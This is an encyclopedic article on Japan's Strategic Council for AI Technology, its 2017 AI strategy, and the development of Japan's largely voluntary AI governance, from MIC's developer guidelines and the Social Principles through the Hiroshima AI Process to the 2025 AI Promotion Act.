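# Japan's Strategic Council for AI Technology and the emergence of Japanese AI governance

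## The council and its part in early AI governance

The Strategic Council for AI Technology was the Japanese government body that drew up the country's first national AI strategy. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe announced the council in April 2016. Most of its members were senior industrialists or heads of research agencies and universities. The council issued the Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy (the 2017 strategy) on 31 March 2017. Official translations also call the council the Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy Council. It is separate from the AI Strategy Council, which the government founded in May 2023.

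In the same years, Japan began to work out its approach to AI governance, meaning the principles, guidelines, laws and institutions through which a society steers how people develop and use AI. Some of these rules are voluntary, or soft law, such as guidelines that a ministry expects companies to follow but that carry no legal penalty. Others are binding, or hard law, which the state can enforce. Japan has kept to voluntary rules for AI in general, and even its AI Promotion Act of May 2025 sets no penalties. How much the council contributed to this approach is disputed. Its members wrote almost nothing about governance in the 2017 strategy, but a year later they set up the panel that drafted Japan's main statement of AI principles.

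### Founding, members and task

On 12 April 2016, at the fifth of a series of public–private dialogues on investment, Abe promised that a new council would set research goals for AI and write a roadmap for turning the research into industry, both within the fiscal year. The council would work without the usual divisions between ministries. Anzai (2017) gives the text of the announcement in *人工知能の未来戦略*, a lecture on the future of AI strategy. The council delivered on 31 March, the last day of the Japanese fiscal year.

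Three ministries were running AI research at the time, each through its own agencies. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which is responsible for telecommunications, had NICT, a communications institute whose researchers worked on language processing, speech translation and the brain. The education and science ministry had JST, a funding agency, and RIKEN, where researchers at a new centre looked for algorithms that learn accurately from little data. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) had NEDO, another funding agency, and AIST, which applied AI to robots and other industrial uses. The council was meant to coordinate these five agencies. MIC called the council the government's "control tower" for AI research and its use in society in a press release issued the same day as the strategy, *Holding Second Joint Symposium on Next Generation Artificial Intelligence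 Technology* (2017).

Yuichiro Anzai, an AI researcher and then president of the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, chaired the council. Kazuo Kyuma, a full-time member of the Cabinet Office's Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, served as adviser. The nine other founding members were the heads of the five agencies, the presidents of the University of Tokyo and Osaka University, and the two chairmen of the industry and technology committee of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. Bureau chiefs from the three ministries also attended. No member was appointed as a lawyer, an ethicist or a consumer representative.

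Anzai listed four goals for the council, none of which concerned ethics, law or safety. The council was to finish the research goals and the roadmap on time, devise and push through solutions as the control tower for AI research, stop ministries from running research separately, and support the agencies' work with universities and companies while cutting duplication.

### The 2017 strategy

The council, which signed the strategy with its Japanese name, 人工知能技術戦略会議 (2017), began by attributing American internet companies' lead in recent AI advances to the data they held. It judged that Japan trailed the United States and China in research papers but had good data from its factories and many social problems on which to try the technology. It also cited a METI survey that put Japan's shortage of advanced IT staff at 15,190 in 2016, with a projected rise to 47,810 by 2020. By the council's own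 rough estimate, eleven leading universities were producing about 864 master's graduates and 155 doctoral graduates a year in AI.

The roadmap has three phases. In the first, until about 2020, companies use AI and data within separate fields. In the second, AI and data come into general use across fields. In the third, which the council expected to begin between 2025 and 2030, the fields join into what it called an ecosystem. The council chose productivity, health (including medical and long-term care) and mobility as priority fields, based on how urgent the social problem was, how much the economy stood to gain and how much AI could contribute. It added information security as a concern common to all three. In mobility, the roadmap goes from systems that help drivers spot hazards to fully automatic driving, with a target of no accidents from human error by 2030. The council warned that these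 dates reflected only what was technically possible. Legal arrangements and public acceptance could delay actual use.

The strategy has only a few scattered sentences on governance. In the most far-reaching one, the council pointed to separate forums that the government had set up for the ethics of AI, intellectual property, personal data and open data, since these issues cut across ministries. Near the end, the council undertook to pass any matter in the strategy that needed institutional change to the Council on Investments for the Future, another government body, and to prompt a timely review there. An annex on joint research by the three centres lists work in the humanities and social sciences on law, ethics, privacy and social effects, without a target or a date.

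The council took a position of its own only under the heading of public understanding. It wrote that deep learning, the method behind most recent advances, was still partly unexplained in theory, but that this was no reason to restrict development, which should come first and be followed by thorough verification. It added that the safety of an AI system depends on the data and the surroundings in which people use it as well as on the algorithm, so service providers and users also need to understand the technology. The first point is a fairly definite view about regulation, but the council gave it a single sentence, in a passage about reassuring people who feared for their jobs.

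### The bodies that studied the social questions

MIC had started earlier, convening a study group in February 2015 on how more intelligent information technology would affect society. The group reported that June. A second panel sat from February to June 2016 and dealt with AI networking, the connection of AI systems with one another and with other systems. According to *政策動向*, the policy chapter of a 2017 white paper on AI from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), the panel assessed likely effects and risks field by field, from the 2020s to the 2040s, and ended with twenty tasks for the future, beginning with principles for AI developers. The panel published its interim report in April 2016, according to MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 開催要綱（改）*, the terms of reference of the body that followed. Abe announced the council that month.

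In October 2016 MIC turned this panel into the Conference toward AI Network Society, with one subcommittee to draft principles for developers and another to assess effects and risks. The conference and the council shared information and cooperated, but neither reported to the other. The organisation chart that Anzai showed in his lecture has NICT and its research in MIC's place and omits the conference.

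The Cabinet Office had its own body, the Advisory Board on AI and Human Society, which met from May 2016 to March 2017 under Yuko Harayama, another member of the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation. *Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Harayama, 2016) shows the board among the Cabinet Office's committees. The Cabinet Office asked it to help AI develop soundly as the key to Society 5.0, the government's name for the society it hopes will succeed the information society, which it counts as the fourth. Society 5.0 would use AI, robots and connected devices both for economic growth and for solving social problems, with people at the centre. The board was to limit itself to technology that existed or soon would, reason from concrete cases, and balance benefits against risks.

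The report by Harayama's board came out in March 2017, the same month as the strategy, and groups the issues under six headings: ethics, law, the economy, society, education and research. A short news item in University Journal Online highlighted some of these issues, including researchers' duty to keep AI under control and new social disorders such as dependence on AI, overconfidence in it and excessive rejection of it. Harayama's board and MIC's conference are very probably among the separate forums the council mentioned, but the strategy does not draw on their findings.

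### Who set up the Social Principles panel

The council's most direct link to governance was the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, a voluntary document with three values and seven principles that the government adopted in March 2019. According to an appendix in the Cabinet Office's text, the council set up the first version of the panel that drafted the principles. On 15 February 2019 the council's successor, the AI Strategy Expert Meeting, re-established the panel under itself. The new panel was to build on the earlier discussions and send the result to the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, which decided innovation policy for the whole government.

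Members agreed to create the panel under the council at the sixth meeting, which the Cabinet Office's *第６回 人工知能技術戦略会議 議事要旨* (2018) dates to 23 March 2018. Anzai reminded them of this agreement at the seventh meeting, on 26 June, according to the Cabinet Office's *第７回 人工知能技術戦略会議 議事録* (2018). A month after the March meeting, the Cabinet Office and five ministries issued the panel's charter, *人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議 運営要綱* (2018). They asked the panel to write principles that Japan could take to the G7 and the OECD, and to draw on MIC's draft guidelines for developers, the ethical guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence and the principles that Keidanren was preparing.

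The panel changed little when it moved to a new parent body. Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo chaired it both times, with Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Computer Science Laboratories as his deputy. Judging by the attendance list in the Cabinet Office's *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018), at least seventeen of the twenty-five people on the 2019 list had belonged to the panel since its first meeting on 8 May 2018. The members were a different mix of people from the council's founders, with two professors from law and policy faculties, a practising lawyer, a director of the Japan Medical Association and the head of a group on technology for the elderly alongside the engineers and executives.

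### An industrial body or a coordinating one?

The council may have been an industrial body, with governance developing alongside it in other offices, or it may have created the central coordination that turned scattered principles into government policy.

The industrial reading fits nearly everything about the council's first two years, including its four goals, the choice of founding members and what happened to regulatory reform. The council had two committees below it, a research committee made up of the directors of the three AI centres and an industry committee under a Keidanren chairman. IPA lists six subjects for the industry committee, including which regulations and institutions the AI industry would need. The committee then formed four task forces, on the roadmap, training, data and tools, and start-ups, but none on regulation or technical standards. Regulation came back only as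 one item in the start-up group's plan, where members, concerned with getting products to market, asked for rules that matched the current level of the technology.

Events in 2018 support the reading of the council as a coordinating body. By then the government had added the health, agriculture and transport ministries and the Cabinet Office to the original three ministries, bringing the total to seven ministries and offices. In June the secretariat told members that the AI society had already written for researchers, MIC for developers and users, METI for companies signing data contracts, and Keidanren for industry. It said that repeating this work would be pointless and that the panel should instead settle higher-level ideals and common principles that all of them could share. No single ministry was well placed to do this coordination.

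The same minutes also show that the council gave the task little attention. After the secretariat's presentation, Anzai asked for questions or comments on the panel. The Cabinet Office recorded none, and he went straight on to the action plan for research, training and data. Later in the meeting Hiroshi Matsumoto, the head of RIKEN, called the panel's work encouraging and urged the council to make sure philosophers and sociologists took part in AI research. When the panel came up again in the action plan, the secretariat presented it as a way to make society more willing to accept AI.

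Coordination was not going well in the council's own field either. Keidanren's Kenichiro Yamanishi complained that the plan looked like a collection of each ministry's existing projects. Kyuma, by now head of the national agricultural research organisation, said there was still no system for assigning each institute a role and checking the results. Anzai answered that the time for debating cooperation had passed and that cooperation should already exist. But he wanted the state to take firm charge of legal and institutional questions that individual bodies could not settle, which went further than the 2017 strategy.

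The council's work carried over into the next national plan, the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *AI Strategy 2019* (2019). An expert draft from that March, the Cabinet Office's *「AI戦略」（有識者提案）* (2019), took the council's roadmap as its premise. The final text, from June, begins its history with the 2017 strategy and acknowledges that Japan had since fallen behind in the use of AI. It also adopts the three values of the Social Principles, asks companies to comply with the principles, and lists ethics and the building of national and international governance among nine tasks for the government. It was the first document to combine the industrial plan with the principles, but the balance between them had changed little, as the chapter on ethics takes up one page out of about sixty.

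On this evidence, the industrial reading describes the council better, and the coordinating reading applies only to a single decision in March 2018. That decision mattered because the panel produced principles that the government adopted and wrote into its strategy, while Harayama's board had ended with a list of issues. But the council gave the panel its place in the hierarchy and little of its content, so it is hard to argue that the principles depended on the council. The Cabinet Office had convened Harayama's board without the council in 2016, and when the council's successor took over the panel, the work continued with largely the same people.

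The change of body in 2019 was part of a pattern of frequent revision. Japan replaced its 2017 strategy after two years and revised the new one in 2022. In *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a 2025 paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, the Japanese policy scholar Ichikawa attributed these revisions to the structure of the government. Ichikawa argued that the first strategy went somewhat astray in execution because the arrangements behind it were inconsistent. Only MIC and METI had any expertise in AI, and theirs was limited. The Cabinet Office, which writes strategy for the whole government, borrowed its staff for short periods, mostly from those two ministries.

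The complaints of June 2018 support the claim about coordination, but they do not show that staffing was the cause. The members who complained cited missing procedures and unclear roles, not officials' lack of knowledge. Ichikawa also observed that Japan's strategies gave less space to ethics and governance than other countries' strategies did, and attributed this to low public interest in the subject, not to ignorance among officials. The staffing account does help explain where the early work on governance was done. The officials who knew something about AI were in MIC and METI, which produced most of the guidelines. MIC issued guidelines for developers in 2017 and for users in 2019, and METI issued guidelines in 2022 for companies putting the principles into practice.

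## Whether Japan's early principles shaped international ones

Japanese officials and scholars who worked on the early principles say that Japan started the international discussion about rules for AI, and the dates support them. In April 2016 Sanae Takaichi, then the minister in charge of MIC, took eight principles for AI developers to a meeting of G7 ministers in Takamatsu. Comparable lists came later, according to a survey of foreign work in the full draft of the 2017 report by MIC's Conference toward AI Network Society. In October 2016 the White House published a list of what AI practitioners should ensure. IEEE, the engineers' association, issued a report on ethical design that December, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds research on safe and beneficial AI, released its Asilomar AI Principles early in 2017.

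Wright (2023), in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, interviewed three experts from the committees that wrote Japan's principles. All three said that the Japanese texts had helped set the international agenda and had influenced the OECD's AI principles of May 2019. The G7 ministers also gave this view some support. Tsuchiya (2018), in a set of slides for MIC called *Towards AI Network Society*, quotes an annex from their Turin meeting of September 2017. The ministers wrote that they were building on a debate begun in Takamatsu, and mentioned MIC's work on guidelines as an example.

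So Japan was early. It is much less clear that the OECD took anything from the Japanese texts.

### Eight principles in Takamatsu

The Japan Times reported the plan for the meeting earlier in April, soon after Google's program AlphaGo had beaten a Go grandmaster. The handout, MIC's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, fits on one page. It concerns AI systems on networks and lists eight principles:

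- **Transparency:** ensuring that people can explain and verify how the system behaves.
- **User assistance:** helping users and giving them suitable opportunities to choose.
- **Controllability:** ensuring that humans can control the system.
- **Security:** ensuring that the system is robust and dependable.
- **Safety:** avoiding danger to the lives and bodies of users and third parties.
- **Privacy:** avoiding infringements of the privacy of users and third parties.
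- **Ethics:** respecting human dignity and individual autonomy in research and development.
- **Accountability:** answering to users and others with a stake in the system.

In the handout, MIC cited the OECD's existing guidelines on privacy and security as a reference for the new guidelines. The OECD therefore had some influence on Japan before Japan could have any on the OECD.

Takaichi asked the G7 countries to lead an international discussion about non-binding guidelines for AI developers. By Japan's account, the other ministers agreed. They did not adopt the eight principles, which MIC had handed out only as a tentative proposal. Accounts from within MIC differ on what the ministers agreed to. Tsuchiya wrote that the discussions would take the drafting of guidelines "into consideration", while the conference wrote that the ministers had agreed to work towards drafting them. Tsuchiya's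 weaker version fits better with what happened at Turin seventeen months after Takamatsu, where the ministers endorsed a general vision of human-centric AI and recognised a need for more discussion.

### The Draft AI R&D Guidelines

The conference wrote the next version, the Draft AI R&D Guidelines, which came out on 28 July 2017, according to MIC's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). By June 2017 its members and subcommittees had met fifteen times, and MIC had held a symposium in Tokyo with foreign guests.

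The conference gave the guidelines the purpose of increasing the benefits of networked AI and limiting its risks. This was meant to protect users, stop harm from spreading and bring about a "wisdom network society", in which people use AI networks to combine what they know. Five basic philosophies come before the principles:

- a human-centred society;
- international sharing of the guidelines, as soft law, and of good practice;
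- a balance between benefits and risks;
- neutrality between technologies, without excessive burdens on developers;
- constant review.

The conference defined AI software as software that can change its own output or program through learning or similar processes, and an AI system as any system that contains such software. Because developers cannot fully foresee what a system will do if it keeps changing, the conference thought AI systems called for more care than ordinary software. The guidelines cover only systems that can connect to a network, because harm from these can cross borders immediately. The conference excluded work in closed laboratories and secure test environments out of respect for academic freedom.

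Eight of the nine principles are the same as those from Takamatsu. The new one, collaboration, is that developers should pay attention to whether AI systems can connect and work together. The conference suggested that developers share information, follow international standards, open their interfaces and license essential patents fairly. Its secretariat had still marked this principle as provisional in a discussion paper of 15 December 2016. Collaboration suited MIC, whose field is networks. One of Wright's interviewees traced the idea of an "AI network society" to a struggle among three ministries over which should be in charge of AI.

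The conference also added comments to each principle. Under ethics, for example, it encouraged developers to guard against unfair discrimination caused by prejudice in training data. But it weakened the principles themselves. In 2016 MIC had written of "ensuring" transparency, controllability and security, but in 2017 developers only had to "pay attention to" them. The conference also moved the reference to humans from the principle of controllability to the comment on it.

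### Controllability and transparency in detail

These two principles would probably require the most effort from developers. Both respond to dangers that the conference saw in networks. An AI system that malfunctions or is attacked may escape control and disable the systems connected to it. If one AI system in a chain is opaque, the whole chain's behaviour can become opaque too.

The June 2017 overview of the conference's draft report, *報告書2017（案）* (2017), said that before release, developers should try to verify and validate that people can control the system. Verification meant checking that the system was formally consistent, and validation that it was sound in substance. Developers should also consider whether humans, or other AI systems that people trust, could supervise the system effectively and deal with problems. The conference listed, as a task for future research, technology that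 would let one AI system monitor another, warn of trouble and, if necessary, stop it, disconnect it from the network or repair it.

Developers need to arrange this supervision only as far as their technology allows, so a company might claim to have followed the guidelines even if nobody could supervise its system effectively. One of the drafters told Wright that computer scientists in the group argued that humans would not be able to control AI in the future, while legal scholars insisted that they must. The drafters chose abstract language and soft law so that both sides could agree.

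On transparency, the conference said developers should pay attention to whether people can check a system's inputs and outputs and explain its judgments, as far as was reasonable for the technology and its use. It did not expect anyone to disclose algorithms, source code or training data, and said that privacy and trade secrets also deserved consideration. Outsiders would therefore learn about a system mainly from its behaviour. The conference had practical uses in mind, since an organisation that cannot explain its AI system's decisions may be unable to answer a freedom-of-information request, a customer or a government inspector.

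### Objections to the guidelines

Members and outside commenters disagreed about which kinds of AI the guidelines should cover. Some wanted to cover only AI as autonomous as a human being, and others only specialised systems without autonomy. A minority of members argued that it was too early to include general AI, AI that can handle many kinds of task, because it was a long way off and including it could restrict the freedom of research.

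The majority included general AI anyway. They noted that experts disagreed about when it would arrive, that no clear line separated it from specialised AI, and that developers would not win public trust by ignoring people's fears. The Japanese drafters were also adapting to foreign texts when they included it. Susumu Hirano, who chaired the drafting subcommittee, told the conference's meeting of 1 June 2017 that leading Western groups such as the Future of Life Institute and IEEE covered general AI, and that a Japanese proposal had to be able to engage with theirs.

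Some also worried that guidelines for researchers would discourage legitimate research. Takehiro Ohya, a law professor at Keio University, relayed the subcommittee's reply that ethics review was spreading from medicine to other fields and would probably reach AI. Without a standard to apply, it argued, reviewers tend to refuse permission out of caution, whereas a researcher who could point to an internationally shared guideline would get approval more easily. The subcommittee therefore favoured covering all developers, including researchers, and its technical adviser, Koichi Hori, said the researchers agreed. This prediction about review boards is plausible, but the minutes record no evidence for it.

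The conference responded to concerns about burden mainly by softening the guidelines. After a public consultation in early 2017, it clarified that it was not setting a standard that developers had to meet. They should keep certain matters in mind and be ready to explain to users how they had handled them. What this involved could vary with the technology, so that the guidelines would not hold back any particular method, such as deep learning. Participants at the Tokyo symposium broadly agreed on a non-binding approach. The conference wrote in the introduction to the guidelines that it was "NOT appropriate" to treat them as a step towards regulation while AI was still developing. Critics who feared a burden on developers got most of what they wanted, and the guidelines contain almost nothing that a developer could breach.

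Preferred Networks, a Japanese deep-learning company, argued in a May 2018 submission to the Social Principles panel that MIC's definition of AI covered ordinary software, such as Japanese typing programs that reorder suggestions based on what the user has typed before and online shops that adjust to each customer. The company said that if the government meant information systems in general, it should say so and drop the word AI. If it meant general AI, it was discussing a hypothesis, and debates based on fiction could draw attention away from real risks. If it meant machine learning, it needed people who understood the technique. The company warned that applying arguments about one of these meanings to another could lead the panel to overlook risks or sacrifice benefits.

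### The Social Principles

The panel, which included Hiroshi Maruyama of Preferred Networks, took about half of this advice. In the Cabinet Office's text of March 2019, it kept the term "AI" but declined to define it, treating AI as "highly complex information systems in general".

The three values are human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. The panel wrote the seven principles that follow for society as a whole, and especially for lawmakers and government bodies:

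- **Human-centric:** AI must not infringe basic rights, and people must decide for themselves how to use it.
- **Education and literacy:** everyone should be able to learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science.
- **Privacy:** the use of personal data must not harm individual freedom, dignity or equality.
- **Security:** society should manage the risks of AI and avoid depending on one or a few types of it.
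- **Fair competition:** no country or company should exploit a dominant position in AI to collect data unfairly.
- **Fairness, accountability and transparency:** people should not suffer undue discrimination and should receive suitable explanations.
- **Innovation:** universities, companies and countries should cooperate, and the government should remove regulatory obstacles.

The aim is an "AI-Ready Society", one that has adapted to use AI effectively and safely. The panel called for changes in people's abilities, social systems such as health care and transport, industry, support for innovation, and governance. For example, companies would base their strategies on AI, and society would convert its information into data that AI can analyse. Wright objected that this subordinates the development of society to technology. The term does suggest this, but the panel also wrote that humans must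 decide what to use AI for.

Developers receive much less attention than in 2017. In one short passage, the panel told developers and businesses that operate AI to write and follow their own principles. It also called for a quick, non-binding international consensus. The Social Principles drop controllability and collaboration as separate principles and add education, fair competition and innovation, so Wright overstates the continuity in describing them as essentially a consolidation of MIC's guidelines for developers and users.

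The panel's way of working explains part of the difference. According to a member whom Wright interviewed, it compared and combined existing international principles and tried to make the result acceptable to both the United States and China. The minutes show that members checked their wording against the European Commission's ethics guidelines. Members also debated a ban on military AI, in line with the article of Japan's constitution that renounces war. Most hesitated to put something so political in an official document, and the panel dropped the idea to keep an international consensus possible. The interviewee concluded that the published principles contained no specifically Japanese values.

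In *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision*, Maruyama (2023) studied the same process by applying quantitative text analysis to the minutes of the panel's eight sessions in 2018, aiming to trace how the principles developed from the topics of each session. (M. Maruyama is not the panel member of the same surname.) This method can track what members discussed, but it cannot by itself establish where they got a principle. The data also end before the panel settled the final text in 2019.

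### Similar wording and evidence of influence

The OECD adopted its principles two months after the Social Principles appeared. In June 2019 ministers of the G20, which Japan chaired that year, endorsed principles that draw on the OECD's. The ministers supported the five principles for people and organisations that develop or operate AI, but only took note of five recommendations for governments (G20, 2019). The table traces controllability and transparency from Takamatsu to the G20 text.

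| Text | Controllability | Transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Eight principles, April 2016 | Ensure that humans can control the system | Ensure that people can explain and verify its behaviour |
| Draft AI R&D Guidelines, July 2017 | Pay attention to control; test in advance; where possible, allow supervision by humans or trusted AI | Pay attention to checking inputs and outputs and explaining judgments; no disclosure of code |
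| Social Principles, March 2019 | No separate principle; people decide how to use AI, and society manages the risks | Explain when AI is in use, how it obtains and uses data, and what makes its results appropriate |
| OECD and G20 principles, May and June 2019 | No separate principle; safeguards such as "capacity for human determination", with traceability and risk management | Tell people when they are dealing with AI; enable them to understand outcomes and challenge harmful ones |

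Transparency appears in all four texts, but controllability is only one example of a safeguard in the OECD and G20 principles. Those principles also cover most of the other subjects from Takamatsu, including safety, security, privacy, dignity and accountability. The three Japanese documents contain nothing equivalent to the chance to challenge a harmful outcome, which is probably the most useful part of the OECD and G20 principles for an ordinary person.

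The overlap is weak evidence that the OECD borrowed from Japan, because by then many organisations had written about the same subjects. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) collected 27 sets of AI principles: thirteen from universities, professional societies and non-profits, ten from industry and four from governments. MIC had written two of the four government sets, which made Japan prominent among states. But the OECD's drafters could have found transparency or accountability in the Asilomar principles, IEEE's report or several companies' lists. The Japanese drafters had also used some of these sources. A member of MIC's conference told Wright that its principles combined existing ones, including those of IEEE and the Future of Life Institute.

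Direct contact between Japan and the OECD is better evidence of influence. In November 2016 Hirano and a colleague presented the conference's work at an OECD forum on AI. Anne Carblanc, who headed the OECD's work on digital economy policy, came to the Tokyo symposium the following March and said she looked forward to the guidelines. In May 2017 MIC reported on the symposium to the OECD's digital economy committee, whose participants favoured further work on guidelines. In October the OECD and MIC held a two-day conference on AI in Paris.

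This evidence makes it likely that Japan helped put AI principles on the OECD's agenda. There is little evidence that Japan shaped their content, since by MIC's own account the OECD participants supported having guidelines but did not endorse MIC's wording. Wright's interviewees made stronger claims, but they were judging the importance of texts they had helped to write. The principles' non-binding form is not strong evidence of Japanese influence either, because OECD recommendations are not legally binding anyway. Drafts or minutes that traced a clause in the OECD principles to a Japanese proposal would settle the question.

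The Takamatsu ministers' meeting did not prompt all the other early work. The White House announced its workshops on AI on 3 May 2016, three days after the meeting ended, so its staff must have begun planning earlier. However, a researcher from MIC described the Japanese draft at an informal session during the Seattle workshop.

The effect of the 2017 guidelines is easier to trace inside Japan. According to *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024), MIC and METI merged them with their later guidelines for users and companies in April 2024. The resulting AI Guidelines for Business are also voluntary.

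## Whether voluntary rules are enough

The main Japanese argument for voluntary rules is speed. AI systems change within months, while a parliament may take years to change a law. Companies also know their own systems better than officials do. METI developed this argument into a model called agile governance, in which the state and others agree on goals and then keep revising the rules and controls used to meet them.

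### Agile governance

A study group at METI set out the model in reports of 2020 and 2021 and restated it in January 2022. The group defined governance as designing and running technical, organisational and social systems that keep risks acceptable while making the most of innovation. Law is one such system, alongside software and company procedures. The group argued that laws reflect the circumstances in which legislators wrote them. Japan's hotel law, for instance, left the status of home-sharing unclear until a separate act settled it in 2018. The group also doubted that anyone could fully predict or control systems made of many other systems, which makes detailed rules hard to write in advance.

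A bank that wants AI to decide on loans, for example, first analyses conditions and risks: what the law requires, what customers expect and how the system could fail them. It then sets goals, such as a limit on wrongful refusals, and designs a system to meet them. The system includes staff, procedures and a way to complain, as well as software. The bank operates the system, keeps records and evaluates the results against the goals. If the results fall short, it changes the design. It also returns to the first step from time to time, because a new technique or law may have made the goals out of date. Throughout, it explains its goals, design and results to customers, regulators and other outsiders.

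The model depends most on the last element, since a company that discloses nothing can complete the whole cycle as a formality. METI's group knew that companies may hide problems, and Facebook was one of its cautionary cases. A former employee alleged in 2021 that the company knew its services could do harm but put profit first.

### Has Japanese policy changed since 2016?

Hiroki Habuka, a lawyer who wrote several of METI's white papers on agile governance, said in CSIS's *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025) that Japanese policy had not changed dramatically since about 2016. Habuka described its three pillars as promoting AI across society, regulating it sector by sector instead of through one general law, and relying on flexible governance shared with companies and others, mostly through soft law. Habuka defended sector-by-sector regulation by arguing that AI, because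 it works by statistics, mostly amplifies existing risks, so the regulators of cars, medical devices or credit can deal with it.

The claim of continuity has one large exception, which Habuka acknowledged. In early 2024 Japan seemed about to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues drafted ideas on legal governance for a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024). In April the party's *AIホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024) called for an approach based on voluntary action, with the minimum necessary hard law. In May the government's AI strategy team devoted part of the Cabinet Office's *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024) to developers of high-impact, high-risk AI.

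By February 2025 the government's experts had returned to existing laws and voluntary measures. Habuka gave three reasons: the risks of advanced models were still hard to assess, the United States and Europe were moving away from strict rules, and the October 2024 election had left the ruling party without a majority. None of these is evidence that voluntary rules had worked. Habuka also has a stake in the question because he represents an association of nearly 100 companies that develops policy recommendations on AI.

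### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan brought the same approach to the G7 when it held the presidency in 2023. G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process that May, and according to Habuka, MIC led the negotiations. In October the G7 published eleven guiding principles for organisations developing advanced AI and a voluntary code of conduct that turns them into actions. Under the code, developers should test their models before release, watch for misuse afterwards, publish what the models can and cannot do, share information about incidents and protect the models from theft.

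At first the G7 had no common way to see who was following the Hiroshima Process code of conduct. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework, in which organisations answer a questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks and the OECD publishes their answers. About twenty organisations reported in the first round that year, including large American and Japanese companies. The published answers provide some of the accountability that agile governance needs, and the shared questionnaire makes companies easier to compare. But each organisation decides whether to report and how much to reveal, and the OECD does not audit the answers.

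### The AI Guidelines for Business

MIC and METI have revised the AI Guidelines for Business about once a year since April 2024. The current version, 1.2, dates from 31 March 2026, and the ministries plan to release the next in late March 2027, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). In version 1.2, the ministries defined two terms for the first time: AI agents, which sense their surroundings and act autonomously towards a goal, and physical AI, which acts on the world through machines such as robots. They advised companies to keep people involved in decisions and to give agents as few permissions as possible.

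In October 2026 the officials who maintain the guidelines called this advice basic and poorly organised. They proposed that the developer build in a "circuit breaker" that stops an agent when it behaves abnormally, that the provider monitor the whole service, and that the company using it write down how to shut it off. Agile governance worked here much as METI intended, because the ministries added a new technology to the guidelines and then criticised their own first attempt.

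Whether companies act on the guidelines is less clear. In a late 2025 survey, 81% of companies knew of them and 46% used them, up from 79% and 40% a year earlier. The companies came from five industry bodies, including the Japan Deep Learning Association, so they probably pay more attention to AI than most. "Use" could also mean anything from glancing at a checklist to consulting the guidelines when turning general policies into internal rules, as the internet company LY Corporation does.

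### The charge of ethics-washing

Ethics-washing means adopting ethical principles to look responsible and put off regulation. Wright accuses the Japanese state of this in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, drawing on official documents from 2014 to 2023 and the three interviews, conducted in 2021.

Wright argues that Japanese officials treat ethics as something to add after the research so that the public will accept the results. In Wright's account, they use principles to gain standing abroad and in domestic politics, and they place the dangers of AI in an imagined future, which draws attention away from present discrimination. The earliest example is the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, which set up an ethics committee after an outcry over a journal cover showing a robot maid as a young woman. The committee's 2017 guidelines did not mention sexism, and its chair assured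 members that there was no immediate plan to check research against them. Wright also cites the researcher Arisa Ema, who found that women made up only 13.8% of the people who wrote the Social Principles, which describe a future society without gender barriers.

This is good evidence that the principles had no means of enforcement and that their drafters did not always follow them. It is weaker evidence about the principles' effects, because Wright did not examine how any company behaved. All three interviewees were drafters, and they spoke before the Hiroshima AI Process and the AI Guidelines for Business existed. The charge also implies some pretence. MIC's conference may have chosen a bad policy, but it wrote openly in 2017 that its guidelines were not a step towards regulation.

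Defenders of the Japanese approach can reply that existing law still binds companies that use AI. A lender or a maker of medical devices answers to its regulator whether or not it uses AI, and the Personal Information Protection Commission oversees the use of personal data. Habuka added that following official guidance sometimes lowers a company's risk in a civil suit, so even soft law has some legal weight. *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026) reported that a government panel began discussing liability in November 2026, so that weight may change.

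The reply is convincing for most uses of AI, but much less so for general-purpose models, whose developers may not belong to any regulated sector. Members of a government working group pointed out in October 2026 that sector laws apply close to the point of use and leave the development and testing of models without rules.

### The AI Promotion Act

In December 2024, the government's experts said legislation should regulate only what companies could not be expected to do voluntarily, according to Jiji Press's *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024). The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office.

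Most of the Act concerns the government itself, as the official English text from Japanese Law Translation (2025) shows. The government must write a basic plan for AI and set up a headquarters of all cabinet ministers under the prime minister. Article 13 requires it to issue guidelines that follow international norms. The AI Strategy Council and its study group had asked in their interim report for guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process, so the G7 code became a basis for Japan's domestic guidance.

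Article 7 is the Act's main provision for companies. Those that develop, provide or use AI in business are to make active use of the technology and "must cooperate" with government measures, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing to cooperate. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a legal guide, calls the obligations on private enterprises limited.

Article 16 contains the state's main power. The government collects information on AI in Japan and abroad, analyses cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use or development has infringed people's rights, and considers how to respond. It can then give companies guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". The article does not explicitly authorise the government to demand documents, enter premises or order a company to change its product.

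The working group heard two criticisms of Article 16 at its first meeting, on 28 October 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), which draws on the Cabinet Office's summary. One was that voluntary information-gathering worked in some areas and not in others. The other was that Article 16 presupposes that someone's rights have already been infringed, and a member asked whether the state could demand a report when harm was only likely.

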